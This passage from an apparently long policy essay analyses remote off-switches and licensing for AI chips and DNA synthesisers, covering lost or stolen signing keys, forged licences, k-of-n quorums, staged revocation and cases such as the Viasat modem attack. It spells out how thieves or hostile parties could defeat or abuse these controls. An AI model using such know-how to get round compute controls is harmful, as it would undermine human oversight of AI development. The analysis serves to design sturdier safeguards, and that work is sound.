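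Ansari's prediction that many states will reject a foreign switch is harder to judge. States already accept a good deal of dependence on foreign technology. Allied air forces continue to fly the F-35, and Ukraine kept using Starlink after 2022 because it had nothing as good. A government that badly wants American AI chips might accept a switch for the same reason, particularly if it could not get the chips otherwise. But it would also have a reason to pay for a replacement, as Russia had after February 2026. A switch might work well for several years and then cover fewer and fewer of the world's chips. If the purpose is to stop dangerous AI anywhere, the chips outside the system matter most.

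Other countries would be even less willing to accept remote disabling if it applied unequally. The Chip Security Act would not apply to chips inside the United States, which makes sense for a law against smuggling. But if a disabling law had the same exemption, other countries would bear all the risk of a mistaken or hostile stoppage. The United States could make the arrangement more credible by putting the chips in its own data centres under the same authority.

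Countries could respond to the objection by sharing control, so that no government could disable another's machines on its own. Sastry and colleagues discuss systems in which several parties must approve a decision, and quorum designs could enforce such a rule in hardware. A country that distrusts the US government might accept a switch that also required the consent of governments it does trust.

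Whether this would satisfy China depends on what the switch is for. If American allies held all the other keys, China would have little reason to regard them as independent. If China's consent were required, China could block any use of the switch to enforce export rules against it. Shared control is therefore poorly suited to disputes between rival countries, but it could work against dangers that all of them want to stop, such as a stolen DNA synthesiser or an AI system that nobody controls.

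The countries would also have to share control of the chip's firmware. If an American manufacturer could still sign an update that bypassed the shared switch, a court order or a secret request to that manufacturer might be enough to stop the chips without the other governments' consent.

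## When the authority's keys are lost, stolen or abandoned

Agreeing on who may use a switch doesn't help if nobody can use it any more, or if a thief can. An outage at a licence service ends when engineers repair it, but a problem with the service's signing key may be permanent. The key is a secret number, often a few dozen bytes long. The authority can lose it, a thief can copy it, mathematicians can find a way to forge its signatures, or the organisation that holds it can close.

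### Destroyed keys

Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys that sign licences, "chips would be permanently disabled". The chips would use up their remaining allowances and then stop. The authority could create a new private key, but each chip checks signatures against a public key in its wiring, and only the old private key matches it. Owners would have to replace every chip. At an assumed $30,000 each, a million chips would cost $30 billion. A fire or a careless administrator could also destroy every copy of the keys.

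Petrie's remedy is to keep several encrypted backups in different places. He would store the keys in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant computers that sign messages without revealing the key. But each backup is also one more copy for a thief to go after. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of destruction and a 0.1% chance of theft each year, independently of the others:

| Copies of the key | Chance of losing all copies in a year | Chance that a thief gets at least one |
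|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 0.3% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.5% |

If loss and theft are equally bad, keeping two copies of the key is best. Even if loss is 100 times as bad as theft, the best number is only three, because with three copies the chance of loss is tiny and each further copy mainly increases the chance of theft.

Real copies are less independent than this. A bug in one model of security module, or an employee with permission to delete the copies, could erase all of them. Encryption can also create a single point of failure. If one password opens every backup, forgetting it makes them all unreadable.

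### Tamper protection that destroys the device

Security modules commonly erase their keys when they detect tampering, a response called zeroisation. An intruder who cannot steal a key may therefore still be able to destroy the module's copy of it, for example by drilling into the case.

Tegmark and Omohundro would put similar protection in the devices themselves. Sensors might measure temperature, acceleration and radiation to detect an intrusion. The device could then erase its keys, blow a fuse that disables the hardware, or destroy dangerous chemicals and biological materials. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that the fuses and similar parts risk "becoming a denial-of-service vector", meaning a way for an attacker to make machines unusable for their owners.

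They also argue that such parts make physical attacks less rewarding. This is true for a thief who wants to use a DNA synthesiser, but not for a saboteur who wants to break it. Someone standing next to a synthesiser could already break it with a hammer, so the added danger comes mostly from events that could trigger many devices at once. If the sensors react to heat, an attacker who shuts down a building's cooling system might destroy every device inside. An earthquake might do the same to devices that react to movement.

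Petrie suggests a milder response than destructive fuses for his chips. A circuit that detects an attempt to disrupt the chip's voltage could reset the chip's usage allowance, so the chip would stop until the owner got a new licence. If one device in 10,000 had a false alarm each year, a fleet of a million would have 100 false alarms a year. The 100 owners affected would need new licences under Petrie's method, but new machines if the chips used destructive fuses.

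### Thieves who can start machines and thieves who can stop them

A thief who copies the signing key in Petrie's scheme can issue unlimited licences, so stolen and forbidden chips can run. Honest owners notice no difference, and the authority may not discover the theft for some time. Even then it can do little to stop the thief, because if it stops signing licences, honest owners' chips stop while the thief's keep running.

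To limit the damage, Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. He aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so each key would cover fewer than 10,000, and a fleet of a million would need more than 100 keys. The authority would be more likely to lose at least one key than if it had only one, but each loss would disable only about 1% of the fleet.

As another protection for websites, a certificate authority generally keeps its most important key, the root key, offline and uses it to approve intermediate keys for everyday signing. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, explains that someone who steals an intermediate key can sign certificates for any website, and cites a recent theft from the company eMudhra. Browser makers can respond with an update that rejects the stolen key. The circuits in Petrie's main design could not keep a list of rejected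 keys, because they have no memory that survives a power cut. They also have no clock, so an expiry date on the intermediate key would not help.

A thief who gains the power to revoke could stop every machine within reach, either by signing kill commands with a stolen key or by deleting every entry on an allow-list.

A thief can sometimes use the same stolen key both to license chips and to disable them. In Petrie's 2024 firmware design, a chip accepts a licence only if its number is higher than any the chip has used before. A thief with the signing key could give a chip a licence with the highest possible number. The chip would run until that licence was exhausted and then reject every later one, including those from the real authority. The firmware could prevent this by limiting how much the number can increase from one licence to the next.

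### The attack on Viasat's modems

On 24 February 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, an outside attacker disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers to the KA-SAT internet satellite, apparently without stealing a signing key. According to Viasat, the American company that owned the network, the attacker got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, which lets people connect to a private network from outside, then moved through the management network and sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to many home modems at once.

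Those commands overwrote data in the modems' memory that they needed to connect. The attack hit most of the active modems in Ukraine and many others elsewhere in Europe. BTW Media reports that the UK, the EU and the United States blamed Russia. It also points out that Viasat has not published its logs or a full forensic report. It is therefore unclear what checks, if any, the modems made before carrying out the commands.

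Viasat said the modems were "not permanently unusable", according to Data Center Dynamics. A factory update could restore them, but a modem without a connection cannot download one. Viasat and its supplier shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was faster, according to iTnews' *Misconfigured VPN behind destructive Viasat attack*. They also had to defend the network while they repaired it. DEF CON's *Defending KA-SAT*, the summary of a talk by Viasat, describes further attacks that continued for many weeks.

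The attack also cut off remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts, made by the German company Enercon, according to Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022). But the turbines failed open and kept generating electricity in automatic mode, as Enercon explained in a statement published by Evwind.

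Enercon replaced damaged modems, and some wind farms switched to mobile connections. *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* (Modern Power Systems, 2022) reports that more than 95% of the turbines were back in contact by 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack. If the turbines had needed a new licence through those modems every 30 days, any still cut off after a month would have stopped. Enercon's own systems were not the target, and the company regarded the loss of contact as collateral damage from the war. An authority could likewise lose contact with its devices because someone attacked a communications company it does not control.

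### When signatures can no longer be trusted

If a signature method is weak, an attacker may be able to forge signatures without stealing a key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. They did not name any algorithms, but said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, years ahead of their earlier schedule.

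The announcement matters for Petrie's off-switch because the switch's main design uses ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves, which are the algorithms most suspected of being weak. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to speed up the same move (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It told them to look for certain algorithms in particular, including elliptic curves other than the large curves P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

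Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384, so he would expect the new advice to include it whether or not there was a new attack. Garrett finds further evidence in Google's plans for Chrome. Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256, a common 256-bit curve, but will continue to trust those that use RSA-2048, an older method that experts had rated as weaker.

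*The New York Times* has since reported that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography, according to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) narrows this to a weaker version. Valsorda is therefore probably right, but nobody has published what resources an attack would require. Petrie does not specify which curve his chips would use, so it is unclear whether the weakness would affect them.

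If P-256 were broken, Chrome could drop it fairly quickly. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, gives websites until 15 March 2027 to replace the affected certificates. Petrie's chips could not be fixed this way. The authority could no longer trust the public key in their wiring, because forgers could sign licences that matched it. Nor could it replace the key, because the key and the circuit that checks signatures are both part of the silicon. It would have to wait for owners to buy new chips.

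Most TPMs (small chips that store a computer's keys) more than a couple of years old have a similar limitation. Garrett notes that they support only RSA-2048 and P-256. He is not sure this is a disaster, because someone with physical access can probably extract a key from a TPM for tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, relying on it adds little risk.

Such a high price would protect a fleet of AI chips much less, because one key may cover all of them. A $100 million attack that unlocked a million chips would cost $100 per chip. Petrie wants his design to withstand a secret project with a $1 billion budget, which could easily afford such an attack. With a separate key for every 10,000 chips, the same attack would cost $10,000 per chip if the attacker had to break each key separately.

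Valsorda advises non-specialists to "make sure you can update things", but Petrie made his keys impossible to update so that nobody could install the wrong one by accident or on purpose. If a chip accepted new keys through signed updates, a forger could install their own key. The chip would then reject the real authority's licences, so a forger who could previously only start chips could also stop them.

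### Several kinds of lock on one chip

Petrie's mix of circuits on each chip also protects against a weak signature method. Some of the circuits would use methods that resist quantum computers. If a third of the circuits used elliptic curves and someone could forge licenses for all of those, the other two thirds would still stop the chip.

Switching to a single newer method would be riskier. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no systems in use, but a chip designer who had chosen HAWK a year earlier could not have replaced it afterwards.

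Petrie also describes a circuit that uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits, and the authoriser has a copy. For each licence, the circuit picks 50 bits at random and the authoriser has to supply their values. An eavesdropper learns up to 50 bits each time, so after 100 licences they would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in the next request. At one guess a second, that would take about a year.

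To make the secret last for five years, these circuits would use monthly licences instead of daily ones. That takes 60 of the 100 licences and leaves 40 for restarts, or eight a year. If a forger defeated all the other circuits, the authority could still stop the chip, but it might have to wait a month.

Mixing circuits also raises the risk that a destroyed or lost key will shut the chip down permanently. If four kinds of circuit each depend on a different key, the permanent loss of any one key stops the chip, so the risk is about four times as high as with one key.

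### Organisations that close

A key can also be intact when nobody is left to use it. In July 2023 the Dutch electric-bike maker VanMoof, which had about 190,000 customers, went bankrupt. Its app unlocked each bike with a digital key from the company's servers, and owners feared losing access if the servers shut down. VanMoof did not hand over its system, but Cowboy, a Belgian competitor, released an app that let owners download their bike's key and store it on their phones. The app worked only because VanMoof's servers were still running. A new owner bought VanMoof about six weeks after the bankruptcy.

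The American company Embodied made Moxie, a $799 robot companion for children that needed the company's servers to hold a conversation. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing. It then prepared an update that let the robots connect to OpenMoxie, free software that owners could run on their own computers. This kept the robots useful, but families had to set up and maintain the replacement server.

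Customers of Futurehome, a Norwegian smart-home company, fared worse after it went bankrupt in May 2025. The business that took over its platform introduced an annual subscription of about $117, and customers had no say over the new terms. Those who refused to pay lost the app and their automated routines, although they could still operate their lights and heaters by hand.

VanMoof's customers could safely have their keys because each key opened only one bike, but the key that signs licences for a certified fleet controls every machine in it. If a closing authority published that key, every machine could run forever, including the stolen ones, while destroying it would eventually stop them all. To keep the fleet working and under control, the authority has to pass the key to a successor.

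If a private firm runs the licence service, the regulator needs to arrange in advance for another firm to be able to take over, because someone winding up a bankrupt company has a duty to its creditors and may sell the key to the highest bidder. The regulator could own the key and keep its own backup, along with a copy of the software. The new firm would have to take over within the renewal margin to keep every device running. With 30-day licences, a gap as long as the six weeks between the bike maker VanMoof's bankruptcy and its sale would stop the whole fleet.

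A service that is closing down could also sign licences in advance to give owners time to find replacements. This could work with Petrie's 2024 design, in which chips can store licences. With his 2025 off-switch, it could work only until the next power cut, when the chip would lose its remaining allowance, however large.

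## Dividing and limiting the power to disable

Passing a signing key to a successor keeps a fleet running, but leaves it dependent on one organisation again. The authority could instead divide the power to sign among n independent parties, each with its own key. In this arrangement, called a k-of-n quorum, a decision takes effect only when k of the parties have signed it.

Petrie and Aarne give a short program that an AI chip could use to check the signatures on an update to its rules. The chip stores a public key for each authorised signer. It ignores signatures from anyone else, counts each signer only once, and accepts the update as soon as it has k valid signatures. Petrie also recommends a quorum for his off-switch, because a thief would then have to steal several keys to issue licences. But if every licence needed three signatures, the two billion licences a day in his example would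 require six billion signatures. No committee could review that many, so each party would have to run a computer that signed nearly everything, and would exercise its power mainly by setting the rules for what the computer refused.

### Agreeing to stop and refusing to continue

Requiring k of n parties to agree has opposite effects on kill commands and on expiring licences. With a kill command, k parties must agree to stop a machine, whereas with an expiring licence, k parties must agree to keep it running. This means n − k + 1 parties can stop a licensed machine by refusing to sign, because only k − 1 willing signers remain.

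If five governments that distrust each other must all sign everything, any one of them can block a kill command, but any one can also shut the fleet down by refusing to sign licences. Ansari suggests that requiring approval from all or a majority of a set of governments could reduce a single party's control over shutdowns. A majority rule would do that, but requiring all of them to sign each licence would give every government the power to shut down the fleet alone.

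The table shows the effect of each choice of k for five signers, assuming that each signer is available 99% of the time and that they fail independently.

| Signatures needed (k) | Parties needed to stop the fleet by kill command | Parties needed to stop it by refusing licences | Chance that a renewal succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 99.99999999% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 99.999995% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 99.999% |
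| 4 | 4 | 2 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 95.1% |

If all five must sign, a renewal succeeds only when all five are available, which has a probability of 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or 95.1%. A device with renewal margin left can try again an hour later, so short, random failures would rarely stop a fleet of such devices, even in the bottom row. A deliberate refusal is more dangerous because it can outlast any margin.

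A higher k makes it harder for thieves to issue licences but easier for a few parties to stop the fleet. With k = 3, it would take three parties to issue a licence and three to stop the fleet.

Renewals will fail much more often than these figures suggest if the signers share a supplier. Suppose three of the five rent servers from the same cloud company, which is down 0.1% of the time. No device can renew during an outage, because only two signers remain and k = 3. Renewals would then fail at least one time in 1,000, about 100 times as often as the table implies. If the company hosted only two signers, the other three could still sign. The parties may not know what they share, as the websites' certificate authorities found when Comodo's servers failed and 14 others failed with them.

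A shared government is more worrying than a shared supplier because it can act deliberately. If three of the five signers are companies in one country, a law or a secret court order could make all three refuse, and the chips would stop just as if each company had decided independently. A designer therefore needs to check who could give orders to each signer. With k = 3, no government should have power over three of them.

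### A quorum that could not travel

The Domain Name System (DNS), which turns internet names into numerical addresses, has relied on a quorum for years. Networks check that the addresses they receive are genuine by using signatures that depend on a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps this key locked away between signing ceremonies. At each ceremony, security experts from around the world help ICANN staff unlock the key and make three months of signatures, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. The company Verisign prepares the request for signatures a month or two in advance and divides each quarter into 10-day slots, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains. Because the signatures expire, they work much like licences.

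The Register (2020) reports that one ceremony in 2020 started late, the first delay in ten years, because a locksmith had to spend two working days drilling out a lock. Then the pandemic kept the experts from travelling to the April ceremony. Domain Incite (2020) reports that without new signatures, the checks would have begun to fail in July, and networks that ran them might have been unable to find signed addresses.

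ICANN's staff proposed using the credentials of three absent experts, who could send them in advance. If they did not, staff would drill open the boxes that held the credentials. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without their owners present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. ICANN's board approved a plan on 16 April (*Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony*, 2020). A reduced ceremony a week later produced signatures for three calendar quarters instead of one (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 41*, 2020). Four experts had transferred their credentials to staff, who stood in for them, according to RIPE Labs (2020).

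The signatures never expired, but ICANN's own staff ended up holding credentials meant for outsiders. A quorum for AI chips would probably face the same pressure in a crisis, when its members are hard to reach and the licences are about to expire.

An international group guards the root key, but *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) lists both of its secure sites in the United States, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. The US government could not easily make foreign experts sign something, but it could probably prevent all signing by closing both sites. If a fleet needed such a key to renew its expiring licences, closing the sites would be enough to stop the fleet.

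### What the AI-hardware proposals specify

The most detailed plans for sharing control over AI chips are in three reports from April 2025 on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. A FlexHEG is a tamper-proof case that holds an AI chip and a second processor, which checks the chip's work and can enforce rules on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a chip might accept a licence from any one of several governments, or require signatures from all or a majority of them.

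*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) presents the any-one option, shown in the top row of the table, as a protection against abuse, because every government in the group would have to refuse before a chip stopped. But one friendly government could keep a chip running even if all the others wanted it to stop.

Aarne and Petrie's basic plan sets one quorum for changing the rules and a smaller one for extending them. All of the approvers, which would probably be major states or blocs, have to sign any new version. Each version expires after a set time, such as three months, and a chip then locks if it doesn't have a newer one. But a smaller number of approvers can extend the current version, so that a failed negotiation doesn't stop every chip.

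Without such extensions, one state could refuse to sign until the others made concessions. The danger would be greatest if that state had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because its refusal would then stop only other states' chips.

Choosing how many approvers an extension should need is hard. If one is enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. If a majority of three is required, any two could refuse and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could report which version they are running, but a state could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Another idea is to keep each approver's key in a device that numbers its signatures and will not sign two conflicting versions. The report leaves the details of this idea to further research.

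Aarne and Petrie also consider giving states different numbers of votes, with k of n votes needed for a new rule. If a state lacks the n − k + 1 votes needed to block a rule, the others could pass one that slows down a type of chip only that state uses. (The report gives the blocking threshold as n − k, but the other states would then still have the k votes they need.) Adding more approvers with a veto makes such abuse harder, but it also slows the adoption of new safety rules and leaves the most risk-tolerant approver in control.

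Petrie and Aarne would let the number of signatures required depend on the decision. Replacing the whole system might take a large majority, while changing a value within a set range might take a smaller one. An update could also change who can approve later updates. This would be useful if a member had to be replaced, but k members might use such an update to expel the rest.

Refusals are also harder to investigate than approvals. A signature proves that the key's owner signed, but Petrie and Aarne note that proving someone did not sign would probably require evidence from every device that holds the key. A state accused of secretly extending the old rules might therefore struggle to prove its innocence.

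*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "pause button" that could halt the training of very large AI models worldwide. A central authority, such as a national regulator or a treaty body, would issue licences for the chips. Renewals could be automatic in normal times, but the authority could refuse them if, for example, a chip moved to a prohibited country or was linked to a banned organisation. The paper suggests that several parties might jointly authorise the release of a finished model, but its account of licensing includes neither a quorum nor a way for owners to contest a refusal.

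Shared control is supposed to answer the objection that states will not accept an off switch under foreign control, so gaps in its design matter. Ansari found no prototype of a system in which several parties jointly approve training runs. His open questions include how to choose the signers and what to do when one doesn't respond. He adds that nobody has designed in detail a way for several jurisdictions to share the authority to disable chips. O'Gara and colleagues also leave licensing by several parties to future research, and Petrie treats who authorises chips as outside the scope of his design.

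### Automatic renewal and rare revocation

Automatic renewals offer another way to divide the power. The licence service would have to renew every device that is not on a revocation list, and only a quorum could add a device to that list. A university's DNA synthesiser, for example, would get its licence each day without anyone having to approve it. To disable it, three of five signers would have to agree to list its serial number.

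Nuclear oversight is divided in a similar way. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects sites and reports violations, while the UN Security Council decides on sanctions.

With this division, if all five signers were unreachable for a month, the authority could not revoke anything, but every device would keep renewing. An owner could also prove mistreatment more easily, by showing that the synthesiser was not on the list and the service had still refused to renew it.

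The separation restrains the licence service only while the service keeps working. If the service stops responding, every device stops when its licence runs out. This needs nobody's agreement, because the service has not revoked anything. The cause might be a cyberattack, a bankruptcy, a government order or a fault that someone only pretends to be repairing.

The authority could appoint five services and let devices accept a licence from any of them. The fleet would then stop working only if none of the five supplied licences. However, any one service could ignore the revocation list and license a stolen synthesiser, and a thief would need only one service's key to do the same.

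To prevent this, the synthesiser could check the list itself. Each licence would come with a copy of the list signed by the quorum, and the synthesiser would stop if its own number were on it. A dishonest service could attach last month's list, from before the theft, so the lists would have to expire and the quorum would have to keep signing new ones. If three of its five members stopped signing, the whole fleet would stop. The quorum, rather than the service, would again be able to stop the fleet by doing nothing.

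If a device stops when it receives no messages, anyone who can block those messages can stop it, no matter how the keys are arranged. Designers can only choose how many parties' messages must fail to arrive before the device stops.

One compromise is to have five services and require licences from any two. The fleet would then stop only if at least four services stopped issuing licences at the same time. On the table's assumptions, the chance of that is about one in 20 million. A thief would need two keys. But a revocation would work only if at least four services refused to license the machine, so two dishonest services could keep it running. An authority for DNA synthesisers might therefore prefer to require three licences.

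If the services stopped responding for several days, the revocation quorum could step in and extend every licence, much as Aarne and Petrie's approvers can extend the current rules. Devices with a clock and a processor that can read new instructions would need only one signed message. Petrie's off-switch could not use such a message, so the quorum would need enough equipment to take over the whole service.

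### Limits on deliberate revocation

An authority can also limit the damage from a mistaken or hostile revocation, for example by using separate keys for batches of devices. In 2016 the *Financial Times* reported that all of Britain's smart electricity meters used the same encryption key for communications, which created a single point of failure. *UK govt warned of smart meter risks in 2012* (Bushell-Embling, 2016) reports that GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, had intervened to improve security.

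A mass disconnection could also harm the grid. ITPro's *Government's smart meter project could be a security risk* reports that the government asked GCHQ to help add layers of security so that nobody could disconnect all the meters at once. The article also quotes a warning that a rogue programmer at a metering company could turn off every meter on a chosen date. Separate keys would not prevent that if all the meters ran the same software.

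With 100 batches and five signers for each, the authority would have 500 keys to protect, and if it kept them all in one building, a single incident there could affect every batch. Each owner's machines should also be spread across batches. If all of a hospital group's machines belonged to one batch, a lost key could close the hospitals, whereas a group with machines spread evenly across all 100 batches would lose about 1% of them. Aarne and Petrie propose distributing chips to customers at random for a related reason, to keep a buyer from obtaining a whole batch that someone has sabotaged. Spreading machines across batches would not help a university with only one synthesiser.

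Staged revocation stops a few devices before the rest. Suppose an authority believes that all one million synthesisers of one model have a dangerous fault. It stops 1% of them on Monday, brings the total to 10% on Tuesday, and stops the rest on Wednesday. If complaints reveal by Monday night that the decision was a mistake, only 10,000 machines have been stopped unnecessarily. If the fault is real, 990,000 dangerous machines run for an extra day, and 900,000 of them run for a second extra day.

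Staging is therefore better for a fault that rarely causes harm than for one that attackers are already exploiting. The authority could let three of its five signers revoke up to 1% of the fleet a day, and require all five signatures to revoke more. A staged release might also have limited the crashes from Google's faulty policy change in June 2025 to one region.

Notice before a revocation helps dishonest owners as well as honest ones, so an authority could give ten days' notice for missing paperwork and none for theft. It might then be tempted to treat every case as an emergency. To discourage this, an immediate revocation could require four signatures instead of three, and lapse after 72 hours unless the quorum confirmed it after hearing from the owner. But if the quorum was slow, a dangerous machine could start again.

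An appeal is useful only if winning it gets the machine running again. The appeals body would need the power to order the licence service to sign a new licence, or a key of its own, which could also be stolen. It would also have to decide quickly. If an idle synthesiser costs a university $5,000 a day, a 30-day wait costs $150,000. If the authority wrongly stopped one machine in 1,000 each year, a fleet of a million would produce about 20 justified appeals a week, plus any unjustified ones. A temporary licence during the appeal would reduce the owner's losses, but would let a dishonest owner keep using the machine by appealing.

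### Permission held in reserve

Staging, notice and appeals do not help devices whose licences have stopped arriving. Those devices need permissions issued in advance. ICANN created such a reserve when it generated nine months of signatures in one ceremony.

An authority could likewise sign licences in advance and deposit them with a third party, such as a court or a foreign regulator, which would hand them out if the service had not responded for, say, five days. Ten of the sample licences in Petrie (2024) would last a chip nearly two months. At ten per chip, a fleet of a million chips would need 10 million licences, which a pair of signing modules like those at Let's Encrypt could produce in under ten minutes. The authority would have to replace the deposit regularly, because the chips reject outdated licence numbers.

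Depositing licences with a third party is safer than keeping a spare copy of the signing key, because a thief could run existing chips for two months with the stolen licences but indefinitely with the key. The deposit is also safer than letting owners keep a reserve, because the third party can withhold licences for any chip that the quorum has revoked.

Depositing signed licences with a third party would slow an emergency stop. If the authority wanted to halt every chip because of a newly discovered danger, the third party could keep them running for two months, either because it disagreed or because it mistook the halt for an outage. Petrie's 2025 off-switch does not allow such deposits, because nobody can sign a licence until the chip has generated its random number.

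An emergency override doesn't depend on anyone outside the building. Hospitals already use something similar for medical records. US health-privacy rules require them to have a procedure for reaching electronic records in an emergency, and many record systems have a "break-glass" function that lets a doctor treating an unconscious stranger open a record that is normally off limits. The doctor usually has to enter a reason, and the system logs the access for later review.

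The log deters abuse because the doctor's reputation and job are at risk. A thief risks neither, and can keep a stolen machine offline so that nobody reads its log. An override on a certified device therefore needs a firm limit as well as a log. It might allow 24 hours of use a year, similar to the emergency start that California requires for cars with starter interrupts. The device would count the hours in memory that the owner cannot reset, and would have to submit its log before renewing its licence.

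Every stolen device would get the same 24 hours. For 10,000 stolen AI chips, that is 240,000 chip-hours, as much as 100 chips deliver in 100 days. This is far too little to train a leading AI model, but it could be enough to misuse an existing one. A day might also be enough for a DNA synthesiser to make something lethal, so its override should probably cover only sequences approved in advance, such as those a hospital needs for diagnostic tests.

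AI chips would always keep some functions if they had a minimal set of rules that nobody could revoke, which Petrie and colleagues call a baseline ruleset and compare to a bill of rights. A chip whose licence or other rules had expired could still work in a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside, and could still run programs that the authorities had previously approved as safe. If those programs included the most popular AI models, an outage would interrupt the development of new models but leave most existing services running.

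Aarne and Petrie add that states might then accept being outvoted, because they could fall back on the baseline if they disliked a new rule. But the authorities could not reliably withdraw an approval if a model later turned out to be dangerous. The baseline would also be very hard to build into early versions.

### If the authority ceases to exist

A government can fall or a treaty can collapse before anyone has arranged a successor. The devices cannot distinguish this from an ordinary outage.

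A rule that devices run freely after a year without contact from their authority would eventually let honest owners use them again. It would also let a thief use a stolen DNA synthesiser after leaving it in a cupboard for a year. The wait would make a stolen AI chip less valuable, because newer chips would have overtaken it, but the synthesiser would still make the same DNA as before.

The authority could instead prepare a final message and divide control of it among institutions in several countries, which would release it only if they agreed that the authority no longer existed. Depending on the device, the message might name a successor's key, allow a short list of safe uses, or remove the need for licences. Anyone who could release it early could free or capture the whole fleet, so releasing it should require a large quorum, such as four of five institutions, but not all five, because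 one of them might have disappeared too.

Aarne and Petrie's requirement that every approver sign new rules has the same weakness. If one of the approving states broke up, as the Soviet Union did in 1991, and nobody inherited its key, the others could keep extending the current rules but could never change them. They could not vote to replace the missing approver unless the rules already allowed this with fewer signatures. The rules might, for example, let the remaining approvers replace any approver that had signed nothing for a year, but this might tempt them to shut a rival out of the process and then declare it absent.

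None of this would help the owners of chips with Petrie's off-switch, because nobody can change those chips' keys. The owners would need somebody to have saved the old private key.
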